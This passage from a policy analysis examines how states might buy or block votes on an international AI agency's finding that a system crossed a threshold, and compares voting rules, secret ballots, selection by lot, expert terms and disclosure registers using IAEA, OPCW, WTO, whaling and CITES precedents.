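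Such pressure worked quickly in Malaysia. Banking executives estimated that by 13 November, before the department released the rule, banks had halted about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). A smuggling investigation and the prospect of new controls had already worried lenders. Malaysia had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of the year (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*), and projects that depended on Chinese customers were most at risk.

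The Malaysian government told data centres to comply with US rules on AI chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that he would also accept an American condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to develop its semiconductor industry. But he refused to stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

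Anwar therefore conceded on American companies but not on Chinese investment, which Malaysia also wanted. Most governments would give up less by abstaining in an international body than by making either concession.

### A hypothetical purchase on a 35-member board

Suppose an AI agency has a board of 35 states that votes by the IAEA's rules, so abstentions do not count and a tied proposal fails. The agency's experts report that a developer in State A has crossed the threshold. State A sits on the board, and many other members use its chips. The numbers in this example are invented.

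Twelve members will vote for the finding whatever A does, and eight, including A, will vote against it. That leaves 15 swing members. Without pressure, 11 of them would vote yes and four would abstain, so the finding would pass by 23 votes to 8.

| Swing members | Vote without pressure | A's likely offer | A's likely threat | What A asks for | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hosts of large data centres | Yes | Quick approval of chip licences | Long reviews of pending licences | No | 8 |
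| 3 wealthy chip buyers | Abstain | More chips, fewer conditions | Loss of approved status | No | 3 |
| 4 heavy users of cloud services and models | Yes | Cheap computing for universities and hospitals | Later access to new models | Abstention | 4 |
| 4 poorer states with few data centres | 3 yes, 1 abstention | Aid, or a small national data centre | Cuts in aid | Nothing at first | 0 |

If the first three groups all agree, the vote is 15 to 15 with five abstentions, and the finding fails. A has to persuade 11 governments, and if any one of them backs out, the finding passes. A would therefore probably ask at least one of the poorer states to abstain as insurance.

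The host countries are the most exposed to threats. If a host has $10 billion of data centres under construction, financed by loans at 8%, a six-month delay in chip deliveries adds about $400 million in interest. Investors would bear most of that, but they would complain to the host government. A could say it held up the chips to check for smuggling. Delaying chips for four countries would cost A's companies little if other buyers were waiting.

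Wealthy states don't need aid, so an ordinary donor can't use it to win their votes. But chips are one of the few things these states can't simply buy, so offers of AI goods could lead them to trade their votes. On the existing evidence, vote buying has mostly involved poorer states.

Threats are less promising against the third group. Cutting off a model that hospitals rely on could harm patients and turn the public against A, so A would do better to offer these states something and ask only for an abstention.

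A could also propose postponing the vote by six months for further tests. This motion would need its own majority, so a 15–15 tie would defeat it. But governments have found it easier to support delay than to reject a measure, as in the 2025 shipping vote.

Brazil is a possible real-world example of a swing member. It abstained when the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, and Brazilian buyers now need American permission to get the most advanced chips. We see no sign that the two are linked, but a state in that position would have reason to consider its chip supply before voting on an American AI system.

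### Limits on what the accused state can buy

Private companies own most of the chips and data centres, so a state can usually block a project abroad more easily than it can order one. The 33 American export groups have 19 lead companies, and selection brings the groups government support but no contracts, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). In November 2026 President Trump announced a plan to restrict American companies from building data centres overseas. The research house Kenanga, quoted by Xinhua, estimated that the big American cloud companies could move only about 36% of their overseas capacity to the United States, because of power shortages there, foreign regulations and customers' need for fast connections. It expected the plan to affect about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity. A threat to remove existing data centres would therefore be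 much less credible than a threat to delay new ones.

The accused developer also has its own reason to pay. It could offer a swing state a research centre or a cheap contract for its models without involving its government. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell such an offer from ordinary business.

Rival suppliers weaken A's position further. A government can turn to Chinese companies if their chips are good enough for its plans, even if A's are better. If it already runs an open model on its own chips, A cannot switch the model off, though it can still refuse to supply more chips. The November rule abolished an export control category for model weights (the files that make up a trained model), which the previous administration had created in January 2025. American officials could still restrict access in other ways.

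A halt could also make the promised chips less valuable. Suppose A offers a government chips that will be worth $100 million if the finding fails, but only $40 million if it passes and developers have to stop training their largest systems. If the government thinks the finding has a 70% chance of passing, the offer is worth 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = $58 million. If it thinks the chance is 20%, the same offer is worth $88 million. A's offer is therefore worth the least when A seems to be losing, which gives A a reason to win over a few governments early and let the others know.

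The effect depends on what the halt covers. If it stopped only systems above the threshold, companies would still need chips to run the rest, and the promised chips might keep most of their value. If it covered more, the data-centre hosts would lose business whether or not A paid them, and some might vote no for that reason alone. The finding's supporters could counter this by compensating every host for its losses, however it voted.

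Poorer states may be the hardest to win over with AI goods, because many lack the electricity to run a large data centre. Instead, A could offer them cheap access to models for clinics or schools, perhaps including the accused system. A government that feared that system would then have to use it in its own public services to accept that part of the offer.

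## Majorities, defaults and board size as protection against buying

The founders of an AI agency could decide how many votes a payer would have to buy, though not what governments charge for them. On 9 September 2026, the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, with 23 members in favour, three against, eight abstaining and one not voting. The table applies other voting rules to the same votes to show how much the rule matters. Two of them are reversed defaults, under which a finding stands unless enough members vote to reject it.

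| Rule | What a blocker would have needed | Smallest group that carries a finding if everyone else votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of those voting (the actual rule) | 10 switches from yes to no | 18 voting yes |
| At least 18 yes votes | 6 switches from yes to abstention | 18 voting yes |
| Two-thirds of those voting | 6 switches from yes to no | 24 voting yes |
| Two-thirds of all 35 members | Nothing, since 23 is one short | 24 voting yes |
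| Stands unless 18 vote to reject | 15 more no votes | 18 abstaining |
| Stands unless 24 vote to reject | 21 more no votes | 12 abstaining |

Under the actual rule, the blocker could also have started with the eight abstainers. If all eight had voted no, it would still have needed six yes voters to switch, making 14 governments in all.

Requiring 18 yes votes, a majority of the whole Board, would have reduced the blocker's task to getting six yes voters to abstain. The effect on the original finding against Iran in June 2025 would have been even larger. Two yes voters could have stopped it by abstaining, whereas under the existing rule eight would have had to switch to no.

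The two rules with a threshold of 18 votes differ only in how they treat abstentions. An abstention helps the blocker if a finding needs 18 yes votes, but helps the finding if it stands unless 18 members reject it. Under the second rule, the blocker therefore has to win over abstainers too, and it needs open no votes, which governments have been more reluctant to give than abstentions or votes for delay.

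These figures are a starting point, because governments voted knowing the actual rule. If the resolution had needed 24 votes, its sponsors would have tried harder to win over the eight abstainers. If the default had been reversed, some of those eight would probably have voted no.

### Inspections that only a large majority can stop

Since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* has let any member state request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead by default unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all members of the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) decide that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

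The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead if just nine of the other 39 members don't vote. Twelve hours is also very little time to bargain with 31 governments.

This rule protects the gathering of evidence but not the finding that may follow. After an inspection, the Council considers whether a breach has occurred, and it decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. That majority is 28 of the 41 members, so 14 can block a finding by abstaining. A payer that could never get the 31 votes needed to keep inspectors out might still get 14 members to abstain and stop the Council from acting on the inspectors' report.

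Nobody has tried this, because no state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, pointed out that the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without asking for an inspection. States have preferred ad hoc missions, including in Syria, Germany and the United Kingdom. In March 2026 France joined in a request for clarification, a milder procedure under the same article, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The state that receives such a request has ten days to answer.

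*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), an American law journal article, argues that the United States should have requested a challenge inspection of Syria's Barzah research site. In January 2017 the OPCW gave Syria ten days' notice of an ordinary inspection there. Syria postponed it, citing security, and so had more than five weeks in which it could have moved anything incriminating. A challenge inspection can take place with as little as 12 hours' notice, and the accused state must soon start recording the vehicles that leave the site.

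The article also quotes a former American official, Laura Holgate, who warned that if inspectors went to Syria and found nothing, Russia could use the result to discredit the OPCW. An accuser takes that risk under any voting rule, so countries may request no inspections even when the rule makes them nearly impossible to block. An AI agency could avoid relying on accusers if its staff had to test every system trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

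The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, argued at length over the same choice. *Article IV*, an American commentary on the treaty's verification rules, calls the two sides "red-light" and "green-light". Red-light states wanted inspections to go ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council voted to stop them. Green-light states wanted the Council to approve each inspection first, some by a two-thirds majority. The negotiators agreed to require 30 yes votes within 96 hours. The Council is to have 51 members, so 22 could block an inspection by abstaining.

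Once the Council has approved an inspection, the default reverses. Under the treaty text published by its organisation, the CTBTO, the inspectors send a progress report within 25 days and then continue unless a majority of all members (26) votes to stop them. If they recommend ending the inspection, it ends unless two-thirds of all members (34) vote to continue. Drilling for radioactive samples needs 26 votes in favour. An AI treaty could also set a different default for each step, so that testing continued automatically but examining a model's internal workings needed approval.

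### Trade rulings and budget fines

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a more extreme reversed default. Under the agreement that preceded the WTO, members adopted a panel's ruling on a trade dispute by consensus, so the government that lost could block it alone. *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*, a guide to the procedure, explains that since 1995 a ruling takes effect within 60 days unless a party appeals or the members agree by consensus to reject it. Consensus means that no member present formally objects. To block a ruling, the loser would therefore have to win over every other government present, including the one that won the case, and no loser has ever done so.

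The United States found it easier to block appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, the tribunal that hears appeals. The WTO's dispute rules require consensus for ordinary decisions, including these appointments, so the United States could block them alone, without paying other countries for their votes. It complained that the judges had exceeded their powers, and from 2017 it refused to agree to any new ones. By December 2019 too few remained to hear a case. A ruling cannot take effect during an appeal, so a government that loses can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a tribunal that has no judges.

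The founders of an AI agency would need to protect appointments as carefully as findings. For example, they could let testers stay in office, and keep the existing budget and approved tests in force, until members agreed on replacements.

In November 2003, the European Union's finance ministers considered stronger measures against France and Germany, whose budget deficits exceeded the agreed limit. The proposals, which came from the European Commission, the EU's executive, did not get the required two-thirds of the weighted votes. France and Germany could each vote on the other's case, though not on their own. The EU later changed the default. Since 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends for a euro-area government with an excessive deficit takes effect unless a large majority of ministers rejects it within ten days.

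Governments then had more reason to lobby the Commission than one another. In 2016, after Spain and Portugal missed their targets, the Commission recommended fining each zero euros, and the ministers agreed. When the EU rewrote its budget rules in 2024, it had still not fined any government for an excessive deficit. A reversed default protects a recommendation only after it is made, so on an AI board, a payer facing such a rule would have more reason to influence the agency's head or its testers before they reported.

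### The return of sanctions on Iran

When the Security Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, it lifted its sanctions but created a way to restore them that Russia and China could not veto. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

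Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a draft to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at the end of the month. The Arms Control Association traces this to Iran and the United States failing to agree on restoring the deal.

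Iran could not have prevented the return of sanctions by buying votes, because three permanent members of the Security Council opposed it and any one of them could have vetoed a resolution that the other 14 members supported. Delay had helped Iran at the IAEA by keeping its case away from the Council, but now it worked against Iran because the sanctions were due to return on a fixed date unless the Council acted.

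Russia and China responded by calling the complaint invalid and refusing to recognise the sanctions. The United States had met a similar objection in 2020, when it tried to restore the sanctions two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members denied that the United States still had the right to do so, and most governments ignored the attempt. If a finding takes effect without a vote, its opponents will dispute whether the conditions for it were met. An AI treaty with such a rule would have to state exactly what starts the waiting period, and who decides when members disagree. Even then, the treaty could not make an unwilling government enforce the result.

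### Larger boards

The IAEA Board had 23 members in 1957 and 25 from 1963, and now has 35. An amendment not yet in force would raise the number to 43. Governments enlarged the Board to represent more regions, not to make its votes harder to buy. Mayhew recounts that African states repeatedly failed to win elected seats in the early years, and that in 1962 the Board let Ghana and Tunisia attend without votes, which some members called "second-class membership".

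A payer has to win more votes on a larger board, but the total cost depends on who fills the new seats. If the Board had already had 43 members in September 2026 and all eight new members had voted yes, the result would have been 31 to 3, and a blocker would have needed to switch 14 votes instead of ten. But if the new members were small states that would sell their votes for very little, the blocker could buy all eight and need only six of the original 35. If those six cost much more than the small states, buying 14 votes on the larger board would be cheaper than buying ten on the existing one. Extra seats therefore protect a finding best if they go to governments the likely payer would struggle to win over at any price.

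The Soviet Union was more concerned with who sat on the Board than with its size. In 1961 it complained of an "automatic voting majority" for the Western powers and their allies, and argued for dividing the seats equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral states. On a board of 33, each bloc would have had 11 seats, and a majority would have required 17, so either side could have won with six neutral votes. The change would have ended any automatic majority, but both superpowers would also have known exactly which governments to court.

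### Double majorities

A double majority requires a decision to win in two groups, or by two different counts. Most decisions of EU ministers need the support of 55% of member states, and those states must have 65% of the EU's population. A rule like this gives opponents a second way to block. Germany, France and Italy together have well over 35% of the population, enough to block a decision under the population rule, so the EU treaty requires a blocking group to contain at least four states.

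On an AI board, a double majority can help or hurt a payer, depending on which side has to win both groups. Suppose a board has 13 designated members and 22 elected ones, like the IAEA's, and that an elected member will sell its vote for $5 million and a designated one for $100 million. In the table, every member starts out against the payer.

| Rule | Cost of blocking a true finding | Cost of buying a false finding |
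|---|---|---|
| 18 of the 35 must vote yes | $90 million | $90 million |
| A majority of each group must vote yes | $55 million | $760 million |
| Stands unless a majority of each group votes no | $760 million | $55 million |

Under the first rule, either payer buys 18 elected members. Under the second, a blocker can buy 11 abstentions in the elected group, which is enough to prevent a majority there. A payer that wants a false finding needs 12 elected members and seven designated ones, which costs $760 million ($60 million for the elected members and $700 million for the designated ones). The third rule reverses these costs.

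The high figure comes almost entirely from the seven designated members. Most of the protection would disappear if the leading AI state had close allies among them that would vote its way without being paid.

### Making false findings cheaper to buy

Any rule that makes it harder to block a true finding also makes it easier to buy approval of a false one. On a 35-member board, the number of yes votes a finding needs and the size of the smallest coalition that can block it always add up to 36, so raising one by a vote lowers the other by a vote. If a finding needs 24 yes votes, 12 abstentions can block it. If a finding stands unless 24 members reject it, 12 abstentions can save it, even when the other 23 members think it is wrong.

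A state whose developers were behind would have reason to buy a false finding, because it could halt a foreign competitor. If the default were reversed, the state would need to buy only abstentions. Leading AI states would see this danger when they negotiated the treaty and might refuse to join on such terms.

The objection is weaker if the reversed default applies only after the agency's experts have reported that a system crossed the threshold. Someone buying a false finding would then need both a mistaken or corrupt report and enough abstentions, while someone paying to defeat a true finding would need to overcome only the report or the vote. Penalties can also discourage false accusations. Under the test-ban treaty, the Council could suspend an abusive accuser's right to request inspections or to serve on the Council. Those penalties would not deter a state that paid others to abstain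 but made no accusation itself.

How the founders should choose depends on the harm each error does. Let p be the probability that an adverse report is correct, M the harm from missing a system that has crossed the threshold, and F the harm from halting one that has not. If the members know nothing that the experts do not, the finding should stand by default when

pM > (1 − p)F.

If reports are right 80% of the time, a finding should stand unless a false one would do more than four times as much harm as a missed one. Suppose a missed finding does $10 billion of harm (M) and a false one does $2 billion (F). Always letting the finding stand then costs an average of 0.2 × 2 = $0.4 billion per report, while always letting a payer block it costs 0.8 × 10 = $8 billion. If reports were right only half the time, a finding should stand only if a missed one would do more harm than a false one.

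Nobody can estimate these harms well. M might include damage that no later vote could undo, which is the best reason for making a finding hard to block. F includes the developer's lost income, but a halt could also deprive people of useful systems, and a state that felt wrongly accused might leave the agreement.

The founders would have more control over F than over M, because they could decide how long a halt lasts. A halt based on a false finding about AI could do harm for decades if it were as hard to lift as the whaling moratorium. If a halt lasted three months and the agency then had to test the system again, a mistake would do much less harm, and the case for a reversed default would be stronger. The second report would need the same default as the first, or a payer could wait three months and block the renewal by buying abstentions.

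## Secret ballots, random selection and disclosure as protection against buying

A payer has to find governments willing to sell their votes and then check that they voted as agreed. Rules that interfere with either step can protect a finding without changing the required majority.

### How secrecy changes the price

If nobody can see how a government voted, nobody can tie a payment to its vote. A payer can still tie payment to the overall result, for example by promising ten governments $20 million each if the body rejects the finding.

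Under open voting, a government's price is roughly c + πL, where c is the cost of being seen to vote no, π is the probability that its vote decides the result, and L is its loss if the finding fails. A secret ballot removes c. It also removes π, because the government's vote now affects both the payment and the loss only when it decides the result. The government will therefore vote no if the payment is larger than L. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars for two invented governments, each with a 10% chance of casting the deciding vote.

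| Government | c | L | Price in an open vote | Price in a secret vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears criticism but cares little about the result | 30 | 10 | 31 | 10 |
| Faces little criticism but cares about the result | 2 | 40 | 6 | 40 |

Secrecy makes the second government much more expensive to buy, because it can no longer sell a vote it expects to make no difference. But secrecy makes the first government cheaper, because only the fear of publicity kept its price up. In the earlier example of seven governments, the votes of B, C and D would cost $60 million in secret instead of $100 million in the open. Secrecy at least prevents Dal Bó's pivotal bribes, because the payer cannot see whose votes were pivotal.

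Vardy and Morgan (2007), in *On the Buyability of Voting Bodies*, also treat a secret ballot as a rule that forces buyers to pay according to the result of the vote. In their model, it protects well against vote buying when rival groups compete for votes, but much less well against a single buyer. Secret ballots may therefore be a weak protection for threshold findings, because the leading AI state may be the only rich bidder.

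Publishing the vote count can also weaken a secret ballot's protection against buying. Suppose a payer promises money to 18 governments if the finding fails with at least 18 no votes, and expects no other government to vote no. If one of the 18 breaks the deal, none of them gets paid, so they have a reason to hold one another to it. An agency could prevent this by announcing only whether the finding passed, but members would then have to trust the people who counted the votes.

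Secrecy gives better protection against threats to individual governments, such as those the United States made before the 2017 vote on Jerusalem. It would not weaken a threat to cut the agency's whole budget, because that threat depends only on the result.

### Empty seats and broken promises

A payer can see who is absent even if it can't see how anyone voted. Morgan and Vardy show in *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* (2012) that under a secret ballot a buyer does best to pay lukewarm opponents to stay at home and lukewarm supporters to turn up. More people then act against their own preferences than under open voting, and buying the result may even cost less. Something like this apparently happened when New York adopted the secret ballot. Cox and Kousser, cited by Guenther, found that newspapers of the time described less vote buying and more payments to unaligned voters to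 stay at home.

Paid absences would help a blocker on a board that ignores abstentions, but a reversed default would make them worthless to it.

Governments also have to believe that the ballot is secret. A delegate can photograph the ballot paper to prove to a payer how they voted, a risk FAO members recognised when they argued about phones. But a payer may not need proof. Ascencio and Chang argue in *Does Vote Buying Undermine Confidence in Ballot Secrecy?* that the offer itself makes voters doubt that their ballots are secret, which helps persuade them to comply. They studied politicians and voters, but the argument seems at least as strong when the payer is a great power with a large intelligence service.

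The best evidence on how governments behave under a secret ballot comes from UN elections. Malone (2000), who ran Canada's successful campaign for a Security Council seat in 1998, describes these contests in *Eyes on the Prize*. Italy's ambassador, Paolo Fulci, advised candidates to discount 10% of written promises and 20% of spoken ones. When Australia lost in 1996, its ambassador blamed "rotten lying bastards"; the country had evidently relied on too many of the promises it received.

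Fulci's figures also mean that governments kept 80–90% of their promises when nobody could check. By Malone's account, nearly all countries traded votes, and they kept those bargains about as often as their other promises. A payer that needs 12 votes and expects a fifth of its sellers to cheat can approach 15. These promises are only a rough guide to bought votes, because many came from governments that supported the candidate anyway, and a bought vote might be less reliable.

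Secret voting also makes it harder for a government to control its own delegate. Malone reports estimates that ambassadors in New York had no instructions, or ignored them, for up to a third of the votes in these elections. Greece took ambassadors and their spouses on cruises of the Greek islands in 1998, and about 110 of those it invited reportedly accepted, but Greece still lost. Under a secret ballot, bribing a delegate might be cheaper than paying a government.

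### Secret votes on whales, wildlife and skating

Japan repeatedly asked the International Whaling Commission to vote in secret. Members refused by 29 votes to 24 in 2004, according to Mail & Guardian's *Japan fails to get secret whaling vote* (2004). Japan said secrecy would let small nations vote without fear of economic or political pressure, and many countries that received Japanese aid supported the proposal. Opponents replied that governments could then condemn whaling in public and make private deals to allow it, The Irish Times' *Japan loses first round in battle to bring back whaling* reports.

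The next year the proposal failed by 30 votes to 27. Three new members that seemed to favour whaling had not paid their dues or had not yet arrived, according to The Irish Times' *Pro-whaling nations suffer early vote defeat*. Their votes would have produced a tie. In 2006 the proposal failed by 33 to 30, with one abstention (Reuters' *Japan loses second key vote at global whaling group* (2006)).

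Japan's support for secret ballots is odd, because they would have stopped it from checking how the governments it was suspected of paying had voted. If Japan had expected its supporters to cheat, it should have preferred open voting. Perhaps it thought that more governments would support whaling if they could vote in secret. Small states with little interest in whales but much to fear from conservationists resemble the first government in the table, whose vote costs less to buy when the ballot is secret.

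The members of CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species, have often voted in secret. According to CITES's *Proposed Amendment to Rule 25 on Methods of Voting* (2013), any member could originally demand a secret ballot, and a later rule required a majority to agree. From 1994, the support of ten members was enough. Over the next six meetings, CITES held 69 secret votes on matters other than elections. Of these, 48 concerned marine species and 17 concerned the African elephant or ivory, all subjects with a lot of money at stake.

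In 2013, Chile and Mexico proposed that a secret ballot under the CITES treaty should need the support of a third of the members present. The treaty's secretariat thought a simple majority could change the rule, but members voted 71 to 56 to require two-thirds. They held that vote by secret ballot at China's request, according to the CITES meeting record. The proposal then got 66 votes to 64, which fell short of two-thirds, according to the reporting service Earth Negotiations Bulletin. A companion proposal to stop members from voting in secret on whether to hold a secret ballot also failed, with 67 votes for and 50 against.

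Zhou, Zeng and Jin (2025), in *Comparing research on rules of procedures and the voting rules*, recommend keeping the CITES secret ballot rule because it protects small and medium-sized countries. They work for the Chinese forestry administration and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so they are close to a government that has used the rule. Because the ballots are unsigned, the voting record cannot show whether a small state used secrecy to resist pressure or to hide the sale of its vote.

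Figure skating offers better evidence, because outsiders can compare a judge's scores with those of other judges. The sport's governing body made judges anonymous, arguing that they could then secretly break any deal to trade votes. The economist Eric Zitzewitz found that judges' bias towards their own countries grew by about 20% afterwards, according to Good Authority's *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*. He concluded that outside scrutiny had restrained the judges more than secrecy protected them. Other changes could have contributed, and favouring one's own country is not the same as selling a vote. But judging a performance is closer to ruling on a contested finding than voting on whaling is.

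The sport's own voting rules delayed the end of anonymity. A proposal to abolish it failed at one congress even though a majority supported it, according to Around the Rings' *ISU Upholds Election Changes* (2021). Members abolished anonymity in 2016, International Figure Skating reported.

For a threshold finding, open voting is probably safer if the public fears the AI system and would punish a government for protecting it. A secret ballot looks better if hardly anyone is following the vote and the main danger is a great power's threats against individual governments.

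### Drawing the voters by lot

An agency could also keep a payer from knowing whose votes it needs. Suppose 60 states belong to an AI agency, which draws nine of them by lot to vote on each finding. Five of the nine must vote yes. A payer already has 20 of the 60 on its side, so on average three of them will be on the panel. The chance that it gets at least five is

P = Σ (from k = 5 to 9) C(20, k) × C(40, 9 − k) / C(60, 9) ≈ 0.126,

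or about 13%. The payer can improve its chances by buying more states before the draw, at an invented price of $10 million each.

| States on the payer's side | Cost of the extra states | Chance of a majority on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0 | 13% |
| 25 | $50 million | 29% |
| 30 | $100 million | 50% |
| 35 | $150 million | 71% |
| 40 | $200 million | 87% |

With 30 states, the payer's chance of winning is exactly one half, because each side holds half of the pool and a panel of nine cannot tie. If all 60 states voted and a finding needed 31 yes votes, those 30 states could always block it, so the draw makes the payer's $100 million much less useful. But a payer with only 20 states, who would have no chance in the full vote, wins 13% of the draws without spending anything.

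One way a payer can reduce the cost is to promise to pay a state only if the draw selects that state and it votes as asked. Each of the ten extra states has a 15% chance of selection, so the average bill falls from $100 million to $15 million. The payer still has to negotiate with all ten beforehand, and any of them could expose it.

The buyer can also wait for the draw and bargain with the panel. Winning over one member raises its chance of a majority from 13% to 34%, winning over two raises it to 64%, and winning over three raises it to 88%. Two purchases after the draw therefore raise its chance more than ten before it, although panel members would know their votes had become more valuable and would charge more. The interval between the draw and the vote is the most important part of the design, and it should probably be hours rather than weeks. All 60 governments would then need to study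 the evidence before the draw, since any of them might have to vote on it.

The agency might instead keep the panel's membership secret. *Thwarting Vote Buying Through Decoy Ballots* proposes giving some voters ballots that do not count. A buyer cannot tell these from real ones and may waste its money on them. Similarly, 51 governments not on the panel could claim to be on it and sell votes they did not have. The idea is attractive for a large electorate, but nine governments and a secretariat might struggle to keep the panel's membership secret from a great power.

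### Experts whom governments cannot reappoint

States could let independent experts make the finding, which would stand unless governments voted to reject it and published their reasons. Voting no would be harder because a government would have to put its name to a technical argument that other scientists could check. The payer's obvious response is to write the argument itself and give it to every government it has bought. To counter this, the agency could let its experts reply in public before the vote. However, it could not also hold a secret ballot, because a government that publishes its reasons for rejecting the finding reveals its vote.

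Experts' bias seems to depend a great deal on who chooses them. Ski jumping's international federation selects the judges for events such as the Olympics, while national federations chose the skating judges at the time of Zitzewitz's research. Judges in both sports favoured their own countries, but ski jumping's federation picked the least biased judges and skating's national federations picked the most biased, according to Dartmouth's *Ski Jumping Gets Olympic Judging Right* (2014). An AI agency that let each government nominate its own expert would be using the same selection method as skating.

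Length of service also affects whether judges favour the states that nominated them. Judges at the European Court of Human Rights, which has one judge from each member state, could seek reappointment until a reform in 2010. Stiansen (2022) found in *(Non)Renewable Terms and Judicial Independence in the European Court of Human Rights* that, after the reform, judges were significantly less likely to favour their nominating states. They also wrote more opinions criticising those states and fewer defending them, according to Molbæk-Steensig's *Judicial independence and impartiality*.

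Secret voting appears to be a poor substitute for a non-renewable term. In *Shaping the bench*, Hermansen and Naurin found that governments considered judges' ideology when deciding whom to reappoint to the Court of Justice of the European Union, even though its judges vote in secret.

These studies concern loyalty to a judge's own government rather than payment by a foreign one, but the mechanism would be similar. A non-renewable term prevents governments from rewarding an expert with reappointment. A company or state could still offer a well-paid job afterwards, and AI experts would get more such offers than most judges. The agency could ban such jobs for some years, if it paid enough to recruit people on those terms.

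### Registers, bans and compensation

The World Health Organization has tried disclosure for the election of its head. WHO's *Code of Conduct for the Election of the Director-General* says that states should not give or promise benefits in return for support. A state that proposes a candidate should also disclose its grants and aid to other members over the previous two years, and WHO extended this disclosure to the campaign period in 2020. The code is not legally binding and contains no penalty for states that ignore it.

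Those dates would miss rewards that come after the vote, as most of Japan's extra aid to new supporters of whaling did. A register for an AI agency would need to cover earlier years, to show what was normal, and several years after each vote. It would also have to include loans from the IMF and the World Bank, debt relief, tariff changes and chip licences, or payers would switch to a form of payment it left out.

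If the register published offers before the vote, each government would see how many others the payer had approached, which can lower the price of every vote. It would be safer for governments to file their entries in confidence before the vote and for the agency to publish them afterwards.

The problem with a ban on vote buying is that someone must prove the payment depended on the vote. Narrow bans on things that officials can check are more promising. Under the Whaling Commission's 2011 rule on bank transfers, which Regnery says members adopted by consensus, staff only have to check where the money came from, without proving anyone's motives.

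A common fund could compensate states that a halt would hurt, regardless of how they voted. Suppose a country expects $150 million of harm from a dangerous system but would lose $400 million of data-centre business if the finding passed. It is $250 million better off if the finding fails, so it will vote no without being bribed. If the fund covers the $400 million, the country is instead $150 million worse off when the finding fails, and a briber who needs its no vote has to offer at least that much. The fund cannot stop a government from taking both the compensation and a bribe, but it reduces the number of no votes a briber gets without paying.

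### Applying the rules to a great power

| Rule | Who could apply it | What it needs from the great power |
|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | Agency staff who run the vote | Nothing, unless it can spy on the ballot |
| Selection by lot | Agency staff, using a draw that members can check | Acceptance of a panel that may exclude it |
| Published reasons | The chair, by refusing to count a rejection without them | Nothing |
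| Single terms for experts | The treaty, once the experts take office | Consent to new appointments, if they need it |
| Register of benefits | Agency auditors, by comparing both governments' entries | Honest entries, which it could withhold |
| Ban on payments | A court or the other members | Evidence and obedience to the ruling |
| Compensation fund | Trustees | Its contribution, paid before any dispute |

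A great power that refused to fill in the register could cite national security or commercial secrecy, especially about chips. The agency would have more influence over the recipients. It could require every government to declare what it had received, and suspend the vote of any that did not. The UN already has a similar penalty for debt. Malone explains that a member that owes more than two years of contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly unless the other members excuse it.

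Suspending governments that sold their votes would do little to a payer that had already bought enough other votes. It would mainly punish poor governments, some of which might have accepted the money under threat. They could reasonably object that the agency punished them for selling votes but could do nothing to the state that bought them.
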